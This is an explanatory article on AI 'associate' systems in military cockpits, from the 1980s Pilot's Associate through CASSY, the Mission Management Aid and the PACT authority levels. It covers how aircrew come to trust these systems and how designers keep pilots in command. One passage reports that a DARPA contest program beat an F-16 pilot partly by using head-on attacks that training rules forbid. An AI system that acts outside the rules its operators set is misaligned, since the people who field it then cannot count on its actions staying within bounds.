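# How aircrew come to trust and accept an AI crewmember

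## The electronic crewmember and the meaning of trust

An AI crewmember, or associate, is an onboard system that does much of a crewmember's work, takes some initiative and stays under the crew's command. It keeps track of what the pilots are doing, carries out some tasks itself and advises on others. Military services began funding these systems in the 1980s, as sensors and data links brought more information into the cockpit than a crew of one or two could handle. From the late 1980s researchers called them electronic crewmembers. The researchers soon found that they had to study trust as well as build working software, because pilots gain nothing from a sound associate if they ignore it and may fly into the ground if they follow a faulty one.

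### What makes a system an associate

Miller (1999), writing with Matthew Hannen of Boeing, lists three traits of an associate in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*. It can perform roughly the same range of activities as a human expert in the job. It takes initiative when necessary but generally follows the human's lead. It also coordinates its actions across all the tasks in progress.

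The US Army helicopter system that Miller and Hannen worked on, for example, had separate software planners for routes, survivability, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance. It rearranged the crew's displays automatically, but a small panel listed the tasks it had inferred, and either pilot could correct the list by pressing a button. When the crew decided to attack, a window opened on the map to explain the recommended firing position. The software checked what else the crew needed to see on the map and moved the window clear of the enemy symbols.

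An autopilot has a much narrower job. The pilot selects a height and a heading, and the autopilot holds them. If a missile site appears ahead, it goes on holding them until the pilot steps in, because nothing in it represents what the crew is trying to achieve. Miller classes even the helicopter's advanced sensors and targeting equipment as traditional automation, because each serves a single function with no explicit reference to the crew's goals.

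The same gap exists in the flight management system, the computer with which airliner crews plan and fly a route. Two Munich engineers, Gerlach and Onken, described it in a paper for Taylor and Reising's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), the proceedings of a workshop on pilots and intelligent systems. The computer can calculate a flight plan, but the pilots must first collect the data, judge the situation and key in the result. In *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, Lenz and Onken (2000) distinguish conventional automation from an associate using the psychologist Jens Rasmussen's three levels of human behaviour, which are practised skill, rule-following and reasoning from knowledge. Conventional automation covers nearly all of the first level, part of the second and only planning calculations in the third. An associate is meant to cover all three, but the prototypes did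 so unevenly.

### From the Pilot's Associate to the workshops

The first large attempt was the American Pilot's Associate. It became a programme in 1985 within the Strategic Computing Program, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a funder of high-risk military research, had begun in 1983. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes a network of cooperating expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn by engineers from human specialists. DARPA funded the work and managed it jointly with the Air Force. The agency also wanted a realistic application on which to test speech processing and parallel computing. *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) lists five subsystems: one assessed the outside situation, one assessed the state of the aircraft, two made plans, and one handled communication with the pilot.

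Opinions of the result differ. According to Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025), an industry analysis, the expert systems could not coordinate with one another, sometimes gave the pilot contradictory recommendations, and failed to make sense of certain manoeuvres. Miller and his Honeywell colleague Victor Riley, who spent years extending the work, told the 1994 workshop that the programme had produced the first associate anyone had seen in action. Both judgements can be true, since a system can work in a demonstration and still be too fragile for combat. But contradictory advice is a failure of the third trait, coordination, and it is hard to call a system an associate without it. Miller and Riley thought that knowledge was perhaps the largest obstacle to fielding one, because engineers had to write each tactic into several modules in matching form and redo this whenever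 tactics or equipment changed.

The US Army took up some of the results in its Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million contract for a two-seat attack and scout helicopter. Miller and Riley explained why the problem was harder in a helicopter. A helicopter can slow down, stop and hover, so its crew may do things in almost any order, and software has more trouble working out which task is under way. The two crewmembers can also swap tasks in mid-flight, so an associate meant to follow "the human's lead" has to know which human to follow. Miller and Riley proposed that it serve each crewmember within that person's area of authority and respect the chain of command where the two conflict. Boeing (1998) advertised an "invisible but always present" associate. The next year Boeing (1999), in a press release about its own system, reported two months of flight tests at Yuma Proving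 Ground in Arizona, with more than 91 sorties in a modified Apache Longbow, and called all of them successful.

European programmes ran at the same time. In Germany, the armed forces university in Munich and the aircraft firm Dornier developed CASSY (Cockpit Assistant System), a civil project for airline-style instrument flying. It produced flight plans, compared the crew's actions with a model of correct behaviour, and tried to distinguish mistakes from deliberate changes of plan. In June 1994 it flew for eleven hours in a test aircraft, on routes from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover, with Lufthansa pilots observing and sometimes taking the second pilot's place. CAMA (Crew Assistant Military Aircraft) applied the approach to military transport, where the crew must also fly low through defended territory. Ten German Air Force pilots flew it in a simulator in 1997 and 1998,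 and test flights followed in March 2000.

France's defence procurement agency started the Copilote Electronique in 1986 and in 1994 funded a three-year development phase for the Rafale fighter. The aim was a ground simulation that did not have to run in strict real time, which suggests the engineers thought a flying version was far off. They expected such systems to reach combat aircraft around 2010. Britain's Mission Management Aid, a five-year programme involving the main avionics and aircraft firms and the defence ministry's research establishment, began in 1988 and concentrated on sensor fusion, situation assessment and replanning for a single-seat attack aircraft. Nine aircrew assessed it in a simulation just before the project closed. Of all these programmes, only the American and German ones have flight tests in this record.

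People from these programmes met at three workshops organised jointly by the British, American and German air forces. The workshops grew out of two talks that US Air Force researchers gave in Britain in April 1987. At both talks, listeners asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, whether a pilot and a computer could be called a team, and why anyone would still need the pilot. The workshops were titled "Can They Work Together?" (1988), "Is the Team Maturing?" (1990) and "Can We Trust the Team?" (Cambridge, September 1994). The aircrew at the 1994 workshop had no objection to an electronic crewmember as long as it caused no surprises and left them in charge.

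By late 2025 the idea had returned with different technology. Forecast International describes AlphaMosaic, battle-management software from the American contractor Leidos, as a close parallel to the Pilot's Associate, with AI agents coordinating in place of expert systems. Leidos has demonstrated it on the F-15EX fighter, and as of October 2025 the US Air Force was testing it, with fielding planned for 2027. Shield AI has put its Hivemind autonomy software on the F-16 VISTA, a research aircraft. The analysts expect crewed fighters to get co-pilot and battle-management software before an AI gets full control of such an expensive aircraft. In civil flying the best-known product is Garmin Autoland, which lands an aircraft if it determines that the pilot cannot. It performs only this emergency function, so it doesn't qualify as an associate by Miller's traits. Ribbit, a Toronto company, has a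 more ambitious autopilot that can taxi, take off, cruise and land a small two-seat aeroplane. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) draws on some 200 hours of tests with it between 2021 and 2023.

### Trust, reliance, acceptance

Trust here means a pilot's willingness to depend on the associate when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the pilot's behavior in leaving a task to the associate, checking it, or taking over. Acceptance is the pilot's willingness to have the associate aboard and use it, whether or not the trust is justified. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the associate can do in the situation, so a pilot with calibrated trust in a poor system may depend on it very little.

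Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force (a different Miller from the Honeywell researcher) opened the Cambridge workshop with a case in which acceptance, reliance and trust differed. Terrain-following radar guides an aircraft over hills and valleys close to the ground. As commander of a squadron of Tornado strike aircraft, he was happy to send crews through poor weather at low level on this radar, because the pilot could monitor it and override it. His acceptance was complete, since the radar was aboard and he authorised its use. Reliance was partial, since the pilot watched while the radar guided the flight. He trusted the pilot and radar together, but would not have trusted the radar alone with the task.

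The example does not show whether his trust was calibrated. To judge that, we would need to know the radar's failure rate and roughly how often a pilot at that height could catch a failure in time. If the radar almost never failed, watching it took attention that the crew could have used elsewhere. If it failed suddenly and often, watching it offered less protection than it seemed to. He also worried about pilots trusting automation too much. Younger pilots, he said, had in some cases learned to rate the automatic systems above their own judgement, and were unsure what to do when something unexpected happened.

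Reliance depends on more than trust, as Riley found in experiments that he and Miller summarised for the same workshop. University students and airline pilots played a simple computer game with two simultaneous tasks, one of which they could hand to automation that sometimes failed. Workload did not affect how much people used the automation, which matched earlier findings. Task difficulty and the automation's reliability had large effects, and fatigue also had an effect. One experiment separated trust from uncertainty about whether the automation was working at that moment, and both influenced the decision to use it. Over a third of the airline pilots kept the automation on throughout its failures, while the students quickly switched it off. A game with a cash prize is very different from flying, but the result suggests that continued use may not be a sign of well-placed trust.

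### Two models of where trust comes from

Researchers at the 1994 workshop used the psychologist Bonnie Muir's 1987 account of how trust in a machine grows in stages. The operator first finds that individual behaviours are predictable, then that the machine is dependable across situations, and finally has faith that it will remain dependable. Two later models, now common starting points, group the influences on trust into categories instead of putting them in sequence as Muir did.

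John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 model divides what a person knows about automation into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how well, such as how often its routes are flyable. Process is how it works, including whether its method suits the situation and makes sense to the pilot. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the pilot is using it for that. A pilot whose trust rests only on the system's good performance in past conditions has little to go on when conditions change, whereas one who understands some of the process can guess where the system will break down.

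Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir's 2015 model divides trust in automation into dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, regardless of the system. Situational trust varies with conditions such as the difficulty of the task, the risk, and the person's workload or confidence. Learned trust comes from what the person already believed about the system, based on its reputation or experience with similar ones, and from what they learn while using it.

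Wang and colleagues applied both models to Ribbit's test crews. Crew members differed in their tolerance for risk, which is a dispositional factor. Earlier experience with ordinary autopilots, a learned factor, probably raised their trust in the new one before they had flown with it, though it may also have raised their expectations. In cruise, the system flew a more precise path and gave a more comfortable ride than the test pilot did, and trust rose slowly, which fits what Lee and See call performance. Just after lift-off, any sudden nose-down movement raised the pilot's stress and lowered trust, even when the movement was safe and stable. Either model can account for this reaction. The pilot doubted how the control software was managing the change from take-off roll to climb (process), and the aircraft was close to the ground, with little room to recover (situation).

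Neither model predicts how far trust would fall in the dip or how long it would take to recover. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that lists of factors help to interpret what crews did but cannot yet give detailed quantitative predictions. They add a third model, in which a pilot intervenes when trust falls below a moving threshold. Their evidence is too thin to support stronger claims, because it comes from two test pilots and three engineers, all from the original test campaign of a company with its own system to sell, and the flights were not designed as trust research.

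### How researchers measure it

Researchers cannot observe willingness directly, so they infer it, most simply by asking. After their simulator missions, the CAMA pilots used scales from 1 (best) to 7 to rate statements such as whether they always understood the system's actions. Lenz and Onken report favourable answers, including on whether CAMA increases flight safety and the probability of survival. The pilots could judge from experience whether they understood the system, but their answers about safety and survival were opinions about combat formed after three simulator missions. Ratings also depend on memory. Ribbit's crews scored their trust between 0 and 1 only afterwards, while reviewing cockpit video and flight data, so the recordings may have influenced some of their scores.

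Counting what pilots do avoids some of this. An experimenter can log how often a pilot overrides the associate, disengages it or turns a feature off. But pilots disengage a system for many reasons. Ribbit's test pilot sometimes took over during taxiing because he was impatient with the system, which accelerated and braked more gently than a human driver would. Wang and colleagues do not report that he feared it would hit anything, yet anyone relying on a simple count would have taken this for distrust. Leaving a system on is just as ambiguous. All eight pilots in the Army's helicopter simulation could have switched off any of the display functions and none did, which Miller reads as a sign of trust and perceived benefit. That may be right, but the pilots may also have left the functions on because switching them off takes effort in the middle of a mission, or because they felt they ought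 to use what was on trial. The pilots in that study also estimated their own frequency of overrides, so that figure shares the weakness of the ratings.

Gaze and body signals may offer a way to measure trust without interrupting the pilot. The CAMA team used eye tracking alongside its questionnaires. Eye tracking can show how often a pilot checks the associate's work, but not whether a pilot who never looks trusts the associate or is distracted. Ribbit's cockpit video showed the pilot's hand hovering over the disengage switch during take-off and landing, ready to take manual control, and away from it in cruise. The hand's position reflects risk as much as trust, since a careful pilot would guard the switch near the ground with almost any system. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of research on people working with intelligent machines, mention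 heart-rate variability and brain activity among the measures that earlier reviewers have examined. Those signals also respond to effort and stress, which are both common in a cockpit.

Even a perfect measure of the pilot's trust would not show whether that trust is calibrated, because calibration also depends on how often the associate was right in the same conditions. That record is easiest to get in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides when the system fails. A review cited by Chen and colleagues found that most of 76 studies of people teamed with autonomous systems were done in laboratories. But participants there risk a poor score or the loss of a small cash prize, and trust, as defined above, concerns what people will do when something is at stake.

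## Which tasks aircrew will hand over

The aircrew at the 1994 Cambridge workshop would accept an electronic crewmember if it did not surprise them and they were always in charge. The second condition allows a wide range of autonomy, from a system that acts only on instruction to, arguably, one that acts alone until the pilot switches it off. British and American researchers tried to find out how much autonomy the system should have for each task.

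### Why aircrew wanted to keep command

Group Captain Miller, who gave the keynote, called this the easy issue. He argued that computers of the time were not equivalent to a human brain, and that nobody could agree on a model of human intelligence to copy. Combat also rewards surprise, and a pilot can surprise the enemy by seeing an opening and doing something that a computer might class as illogical. He wanted the computer to do the more mundane work of flying the aircraft while the human fought the battle.

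The argument from surprise is weaker now. In a DARPA contest in August 2020, a program from the small firm Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated gun fights, partly by using head-on attacks that training rules forbid. But the simulator gave the program perfect information about its opponent, which it would not have in real combat.

Six groups of aircrew, cockpit designers and AI specialists discussed the same issues at the end of the workshop and gave more practical reasons. One group agreed that the crew should have the final say and wanted to introduce the electronic crewmember in steps. Another noted that the idea of a complete electronic crewmember made pilots anxious, and proposed starting with software that monitored the health of the aircraft's systems. A third pointed out that crews needed information, and that an electronic crewmember was only one way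 to present it and not necessarily the best. It suggested starting with an aid that would show pilots how likely a weapon was to hit a given target, because weapons differ too much for pilots to predict this themselves.

The sixth group worried that a pilot who only supervised a poorly designed system would become complacent. It then decided that complacency should not be a major problem, since everyone intended the pilot to be in control. But that intention doesn't rule out complacency. The young pilots the Group Captain described were formally in command of their automatic systems, and some still rated those systems above their own judgement.

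In their summary, Taylor and Reising report that aircrew did not want to become "tag along button pushers". They wanted aids that gave them information relevant to their own decisions without second-guessing them. The editors added that missions were getting so complex, and crews so small, that some automated help with the decisions themselves would probably be necessary. An aid that never second-guesses aircrew also cannot catch their mistakes, and the pilots who flew with CASSY, the German civil associate, were happy for it to catch theirs. It warned them when they departed from the expected actions, and they considered its warnings justified. Perhaps aircrew mind being corrected on procedure less than on tactics.

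The Group Captain would divide the work according to the consequences of a mistake. He would let the machine decide alone on routine tasks where mistakes were tolerable, but wanted both human and machine involved in life-threatening situations. He expected a range of predictable levels of automation between the two, and warned that always choosing the cautious option would overload the pilot.

### Nine aircrew and the Mission Management Aid

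The final assessment of Britain's Mission Management Aid let aircrew decide, task by task, how to divide the work with the aid. Jo Davies of British Aerospace described it in Taylor and Reising's proceedings. Nine aircrew with experience of many aircraft types sat at a workstation and watched a scripted attack mission from Munster to a power station in the Harz mountains. One screen showed a map with the missile threats and the aid's messages, and the other showed fuel, weapons and warnings.

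On the way out, a fuel transfer failed and one of the navigation systems degraded, so the aid suggested climbing to 1,000 feet above the ground. When the attack was delayed by three minutes, it proposed an orbit to lose the time. It set the identification transponder to standby as the aircraft entered hostile territory, and armed the weapons near the target. During the attack, an SA-13, a short-range missile system, acquired the aircraft with no time to re-route, so the aid released chaff and flares. On the way home, it warned of low fuel and offered another airfield or a tanker.

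Afterwards each aircrew member filled in a questionnaire, judging whether each task suited a machine, whether the aid had done it satisfactorily, and which of three levels of authority the aid should have. At the first level, the aid does the task without informing the pilot. At the second, it does the task and informs the pilot. At the third, it waits for an instruction.

All the basic monitoring tasks went to the first level, and Davies reports that aircrew immediately accepted the aid for fuel and time management. A typical time task was checking whether the aircraft could reach its next waypoint on schedule. The software compared the required speed with the speed limit, worked out whether the fuel would last, and warned the pilot if either check failed. Aircrew were already doing these checks in their heads, which took a lot of effort.

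Re-routing was the task the crews were reluctant to hand over. Eight of the nine would let the aid do it only when instructed. Two complained that the aid's routes ignored factors they would normally weigh, such as the weather. The crews preferred to change the route by hand and have the aid work out how the change would affect time, fuel and exposure to threats.

Opinion on weapons and defences was more mixed. Three of the nine were uneasy about the aid handling the defensive options, and two about automatic weapon arming. Only one wanted the aid to handle both attack and defensive options solely on instruction, and the remaining tasks went to the second level, where the aid acts and reports. Davies describes fairly unanimous resistance to giving the aid the same responsibility for navigation and electronic warfare as for fuel and time. The navigation ratings support this, but those for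 electronic warfare suggest milder resistance, with most of the aircrew willing to let the aid release chaff and flares as long as it told them.

The Group Captain's rule does not quite predict this pattern. Running out of fuel over hostile territory is life-threatening, yet the aircrew handed over the fuel calculations at once. A better explanation may be that these calculations have one right answer, which can be worked out from the aircraft's data, and that a mistake usually takes time to do harm. A choice of route has several defensible answers, and the aid lacked some of the facts needed to choose between them.

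The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has since distinguished automation that carries out control tasks from automation that calculates and presents information, and gives fuel calculation as an example of the second. On that view, the aircrew gave up little when they handed over fuel and time tasks, because they mostly let the machine do the arithmetic and still decided what to do with the result.

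Davies calls the exercise a hands-off preview in a canned scenario. The aircrew did not have to fly, so they never had to judge a proposed route while keeping a fast jet clear of the ground. A pilot with that workload might accept a route that looked poor from a desk, or might stop trusting the silent fuel monitor and start checking it. Many of the aircrew feared that the aid would be badly wrong, but the script gave it few chances to be. They doubted that the sensors feeding it were good enough, and Davies thinks this doubt came partly from their experience of radar warning receivers. The exercise could show what the aircrew would accept, but not how they would rely on the aid or whether a mission would go better with the tasks divided as they wished.

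Davies thought the aid's message display, though contrived, showed how easily such a system could overload a pilot with interruptions. This problem would only get worse in flight. Each task at the second or third level produces a message, so a crew that insists on hearing about everything must divert more of its attention to messages.

### The First Law of Adaptive Aiding

The three levels cover tasks a machine may take from the pilot, but not tasks it hands back. The American engineer William Rouse and his colleagues studied adaptive aiding, which is help that starts, stops or changes form as the demands on the operator change. Their First Law of Adaptive Aiding holds that computers may take tasks but may not give them.

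In a paper for the Cambridge workshop, three British defence researchers, Taylor, Shadrake and Haugh, described early experiments with an intelligent decision aid. The human and the computer each picked a reasonable course of action, but the two conflicted. Rouse's group concluded that the human should make the final decision. It held that people should be able to do any task they chose, that the computer should help where they chose to delegate, and that the default should be manual control.

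The group also found a fixed division of tasks inefficient. It modelled the human and the computer as two servers handling queues of tasks. If each can handle only its own tasks, one can be idle while the other's queue grows, so a flexible division is more efficient. This was a reason to let the computer take on some of the pilot's tasks at busy times, with the pilot's explicit or implied consent.

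The queue model seems to support moving tasks in both directions, so the ban on the computer giving tasks to the pilot needs a further reason. One reason is that if the computer wrongly takes a task, the pilot only has to take it back, whereas a task wrongly given may go to a pilot who is already busy and may not notice the change, leaving nobody doing it. Taylor and his colleagues make the related point that shifting tasks makes sense only if each party knows what the other is doing.

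Some evidence supports letting the user decide which tasks to hand over. Andes and Rouse (1992), in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, cite an earlier experiment in which the availability of an aid, and who controlled it, could affect people's performance even when the aid was not in use. They infer that leaving allocation to the user may improve the performance of the whole system. Their own study suggests that designers are a poor substitute. When designers specified aiding for events in a fighter mission, each was consistent, but they differed substantially from one another. If an associate's authority levels are fixed, they therefore depend on which engineer set them.

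They also recommend making sure that users feel in charge even after delegating authority to the aid, which is more questionable. Feeling in charge helps acceptance, but a pilot who feels in charge without being so has badly calibrated trust. They note too that people can overrate their own performance and want an aid to be better than they are, so an aid may have to be much better than its users before they accept it. This may partly explain why the Mission Management Aid's routes met such resistance.

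The case for breaking the First Law is that pilots get worse at tasks they never do. Taylor and his colleagues describe how dependence on automation reduces awareness of the system and erodes manual skill, which matters most when the automation fails and the pilot has to take over. People are also poor at noticing failures in a task that a machine has been doing for a long time. Research they cite found that alternating automation with short spells of manual control reduced these lapses. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites seven studies for the claim that adaptive automation improves performance, lowers workload and preserves skills, but in a single sentence, so it is hard to tell which of them measured skill.

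Taylor and his colleagues thought that automatic hand-backs came close to violating the law, and that without careful procedures they would make the system unpredictable, breaching the aircrew's other condition of no surprises. Agreeing on hand-backs in advance avoids most of the trouble. If a pilot agrees before take-off to fly certain legs by hand, the computer carries out the pilot's decision when it returns control at the start of each leg. Hand-backs that the pilot hasn't agreed to are more worrying when they come in a busy period, and Taylor's team built these into an experiment on uncooperative aiding. No rule can prevent them entirely, because the crew must take over whenever automation fails. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic when the airspeed readings became unreliable, and the startled crew had to fly the aircraft by hand.

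### Agreeing authority before flight

Taylor later worked on the Cognitive Cockpit, a British defence research project of the late 1990s and early 2000s, where he and his colleagues turned prior agreement into a scheme called PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks). The pilot gives each task an authority level while planning the mission, can change that level in flight, and can agree rules in advance under which it changes automatically. The scheme has six levels, with names partly borrowed from the terms armies use for one unit supporting another. The right-hand column below illustrates them with the task of re-routing round a missile site that has just appeared.

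| PACT level | What the computer may do | Re-routing round a new missile site |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing beyond direct commands | The pilot sees the site on the map and draws a new route |
| 1. At call | Advise if the pilot asks | The pilot asks for a route and the computer shows one |
| 2. Advisory | Advise without waiting for a request | The computer shows a route at once, and the pilot decides whether to fly it |
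| 3. In support | Advise, then act if the pilot authorises it | The computer shows a route, the pilot accepts it, and the computer flies it |
| 4. Direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | The computer announces the new route and turns on to it unless the pilot cancels |
| 5. Automatic | Act with full autonomy, though the pilot can interrupt | The computer flies the new route, and the pilot can only break in |

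Someone who shared the views of the Mission Management Aid's aircrew would probably put re-routing at level 3 or below, fuel monitoring at level 5, and chaff and flares at level 4 or 5. Unlike Davies's three levels, the six include a veto. A better-known scale, published by Parasuraman and colleagues in 2000 and reproduced in *The Adaptive Automation Design*, has ten levels, including a veto that gives the human a limited time to stop the computer before it acts. Its other levels make finer distinctions, such as whether the computer offers all the options, a few or only one, and whether it reports afterwards always, on request or only when it decides to. Choosing among ten levels for every task would make the briefing long, and six is already a lot for a pilot planning a sortie.

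The aircrew asked to draw the route themselves and have the machine criticise it. None of these scales properly covers that arrangement, because in all of them the computer proposes and the human approves.

In guidance published in 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classified AI systems by level, mainly so that it could ask for more evidence as the human's authority shrinks. Level 1 systems assist the human by helping to take in and analyse information (1A) or by supporting decisions (1B). Level 2 systems team with the human. A 2A system carries out tasks under the human's direction with a fixed division of work, while a 2B system works jointly with the human and can change the division as the situation changes. Level 3 is advanced automation, with a human who can still step in when alerted (3A) or with no human oversight (3B).

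PACT's at-call and advisory levels correspond roughly to EASA's 1B, and its in-support level to 2A. Direct support falls somewhere in level 2, depending on how much the system decides for itself. PACT has no equivalent of 3B, since the pilot can interrupt even its automatic level. The larger difference is that the manufacturer settles a product's EASA level before certification, while the pilot sets a PACT level for each task on each sortie. An associate using PACT could therefore occupy several EASA levels in one flight, and the manufacturer would presumably have to satisfy the regulator for the highest level a pilot might select. EASA's 2B also reopens the argument over the First Law, because a system that can renegotiate the division of work can propose to give tasks back.

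### When there is no time to object

The pilot's authority under any of these schemes means little without time to use it. A missile of the SA-13's class covers five kilometres in about ten seconds. In that time a pilot under direct support would have to notice the computer's announcement, work out whether the warning was real, and decide whether to cancel. Few could do this reliably while flying an attack, and a hasty cancellation could be wrong. For such a task, direct support is therefore effectively automatic action with an added message. For the same reason, the designers of the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on American fighters had it take control without asking.

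The objection doesn't hold for slower tasks. If the crew of a jet flying at 250 metres a second learn of the same missile site 20 kilometres ahead, they have about a minute before they come within range. That is enough time to look at a proposed route and reject it, at least if nothing else is going wrong. This fits the preferences of Davies's aircrew well, since they mostly gave up the decision they had no time to make but kept the other.

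Where a task takes only seconds, the pilot exercises authority mainly by choosing settings on the ground. That authority is real only if the pilot knows enough to choose. Someone who sets chaff and flares to automatic needs to know how often the sensors raise false alarms, because every false alarm wastes flares the aircraft may need later. The choice also assumes that the mission will resemble the plan. One of the Cambridge groups doubted this, arguing that future missions would be so unpredictable that any tailoring to a limited set of circumstances would soon be out of date. PACT lets the pilot change levels in flight, but that is a bad time to revise settings if the plan has just failed.

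A junior pilot may defer to an electronic crewmember even with a whole minute to act. One issue the workshop collected was who would be bold enough to shut down an electronic crewmember with triple redundancy, meaning three independent channels that all agree.

Pilots cannot delegate authority they do not hold. The Group Captain reminded the workshop that commanders often require a pilot to identify a target by eye before attacking, partly because they distrust the sensors. He added that such rules are also the politicians' last means of controlling events on the battlefield. He expected better systems to increase confidence of success but allow little extra freedom to act. A pilot can set weapon arming to automatic, but under such rules cannot hand the decision to fire to a machine, however good it is.

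## How an associate stays predictable by following the crew's intent

An associate that rearranges the cockpit displays by itself could break the aircrew's other condition, that it should not surprise them. The page a pilot is reading may disappear, or the map may change scale in the middle of a turn. Waiting for a button press before changing anything would avoid this, but it would leave the rearranging to the crew. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate instead identified the task the crew was doing and showed the information that Army training associates with that task. A pilot who has just met an unexpected enemy should then have a fair idea of what will appear on the screens.

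Following the crew's intent depends on intent estimation, which means inferring their current task or goal from their actions and the situation. The crew could tell the associate what they are doing, but that takes time. McCoy, a human factors engineer at the McDonnell Aircraft Company, saw limited time and high workload as the main reasons for a fighter associate to infer the pilot's intent itself.

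### Inside the Cockpit Information Manager

The Cockpit Information Manager was the part of the helicopter associate that ran the displays. Miller (the Honeywell researcher) and Hannen describe it as organised around tasks, meaning that it worked out what the crew was trying to do and selected the information they needed for that. A simpler system might react to states, for example by showing the fuel page whenever fuel falls below a limit.

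It drew on two stores of information that all the associate's modules shared. The context model held the associate's current picture of the aircraft and the world outside. The task network held every task the crew could perform in the aircraft, with alternative ways of performing each one. Before take-off, it was set up to match the mission plan. Each task had conditions that started it and conditions that ended it. When a pilot's action or an outside event met one of these conditions, the network marked the task as active or complete. The network therefore always had a list of what the crew was doing, what they had finished and what should come next.

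Crews depart from their plans, so the manager also had a crew intent estimator. This compared the pilots' actions and outside events with the plan, and estimated whether the crew was still following it or had changed its goal. It used templates, which are stored patterns of the actions that make up a task. For example, the sensors of the time could not detect soldiers firing rifles at the helicopter, but the pilot might respond by weaving, swinging the gun round and talking on the radio. The estimator could recognise this pattern as a reaction to an enemy and update the task network.

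Whenever the list of active tasks changed, the manager worked out a new arrangement of the cockpit, starting with who should do each task. The pilots could approve several options in advance and say which they preferred, and the manager could choose only among the approved ones. For a spot report, a short message about an enemy sighting, the pilots might allow the copilot to do it alone, the automation to do it with the copilot's approval, or the automation to do it without asking.

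Each option came with a prioritized list of what the pilots would need to know. The manager then chose symbols, sounds and display pages to supply that information, and decided which screen or audio channel should carry each. Next it estimated how much work the arrangement would give each pilot.

While making its choices, the manager recorded every way in which the arrangement departed from the ideal. It penalized arrangements that put things where the pilots would not expect them, left out information they needed or made the displays unstable. In the last step, it combined these penalties with the workload estimate into a score. If there was time, the manager revised its choices and scored the result again, and when time ran out it sent the best arrangement to the screens.

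Suppose a threat appears while the copilot is studying the map on the left-hand screen. The associate could put a sensor page on the left and move the map to the centre, or it could leave the map alone and put the sensor page in the centre, replacing a page that nobody needs any more. Both arrangements give the copilot the same information, but the penalties make the second score better because it moves less. Miller reports that only some of the recalculations changed anything the crew could see.

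The score treats predictability as one factor among several, so a pressing need for information can outweigh it. The time limit might also have made the displays less predictable, since a search that stops early could produce different layouts in two situations that look alike to a pilot. As a further safeguard, though, the manager only chose and arranged elements within the strict format conventions of military cockpits, which let pilots transfer their training from one aircraft to another. The Army also trains its helicopter crews thoroughly in set procedures, so a list of the information each task requires is likely to match what the crew expects.

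Miller says the designers put pilot acceptance above everything else. He also says flexibility, and even the operator's autonomy, may sometimes be sacrificed for a faster reaction. This seems to conflict with the aircrew's insistence on being in charge, but a pilot can undo an unwanted map change far more easily than an unwanted missile launch.

### Two minutes with an unexpected enemy

Miller explains the manager's behaviour with a scenario lasting about two minutes. A crew is flying a reconnaissance mission into enemy territory. They need to navigate, so the map shows the route, the passage points and the phase lines, which commanders use to coordinate movement. It covers a wide area, mostly ahead of the helicopter, with little terrain detail.

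Then the sensors detect an enemy that was not in the plan. The detection activates a task called actions on contact, the Army's drill for this situation. The crew manoeuvres to make the helicopter harder to detect, scans with the sensors to find out what it is facing, and sends a spot report. The manager would normally fill each pilot's three screens with a sensor page, the map and a flight page with basic flying information. It removes most of the navigation symbols from the map and adds the enemy's position, the area its weapons can reach and the area where the enemy and the helicopter can see each other. The map also zooms in because the pilot now needs to see the ground near the threat and along possible escape paths in detail. If the crew has another urgent task at the same time, the screens may look different.

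The crew now decides to fight. The estimator infers this from their behaviour and activates the attack task, and a weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page. The window that explains the recommended firing position shows nine scores based on the Army's standard criteria. It usually appears at the lower right of the map, but in the scenario important enemy tracks are there, so the manager puts it elsewhere.

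Moving the window shows how predictability and usefulness can conflict. A pilot used to looking at the lower right has to search for the window, but leaving it there would hide the enemy. When the crew flies out after engaging the targets and assessing the damage, the navigation symbols and the wide view return.

### The four buttons

The pilots saw only the estimator's effects on the screens. If the map suddenly zoomed in, they might not know whether the associate had spotted a threat or misread a turn. The panel of inferred tasks let them check, and correct the associate if necessary. Its four small buttons with lit text, at the upper right of each pilot's instrument panel, showed the current phase of the mission and the most important task for each of the pilot, the copilot and the associate.

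Miller says that earlier associates had no such direct way to see and correct the inferred intent. If the associate wrongly assumes that the crew is reacting to an enemy, it may change several pages, the symbols and the scale of the map. Without the buttons, the pilot would have to reverse each change separately, and the manager might make the same changes again at the next recalculation. Correcting the intent with the buttons should bring back the right set of displays in one step.

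However, the buttons show only the highest-priority task for each crewmember, so the crew could miss an error about a less important task. The buttons also help only if the pilot looks at them, and the estimator matters most when the pilot is busy with an enemy.

### What eight pilots thought in 1998

Boeing tested the associate in its full-mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona, in February and March 1998. Four two-pilot crews each trained and flew together, as they would in the field. Over two weeks, each pilot received an average of 13.9 hours of classroom training and 10.8 hours in the simulator. The crews had realistic objectives and chose their own tactics. People played the operations centre, friendly artillery and one to three other helicopters, and could change the mission by radio.

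Each crew flew 14 short scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes, seven with the associate and seven without. These scenarios focused on particular functions and were sometimes fragmentary or unrealistic. Each crew then flew four full missions of 1 to 1.5 hours, two in a row with the associate and two in a row without. Boeing varied which came first to limit the effect of practice. Crews had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment whether or not they had the associate's software.

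The team left the allocation of tasks between pilots and automation out of the simulator for lack of time and money. Intent estimation worked only for actions on contact, so the trial did not cover the later step in the scenario where the estimator inferred that the crew meant to attack. The pilots therefore mainly judged a system for managing displays.

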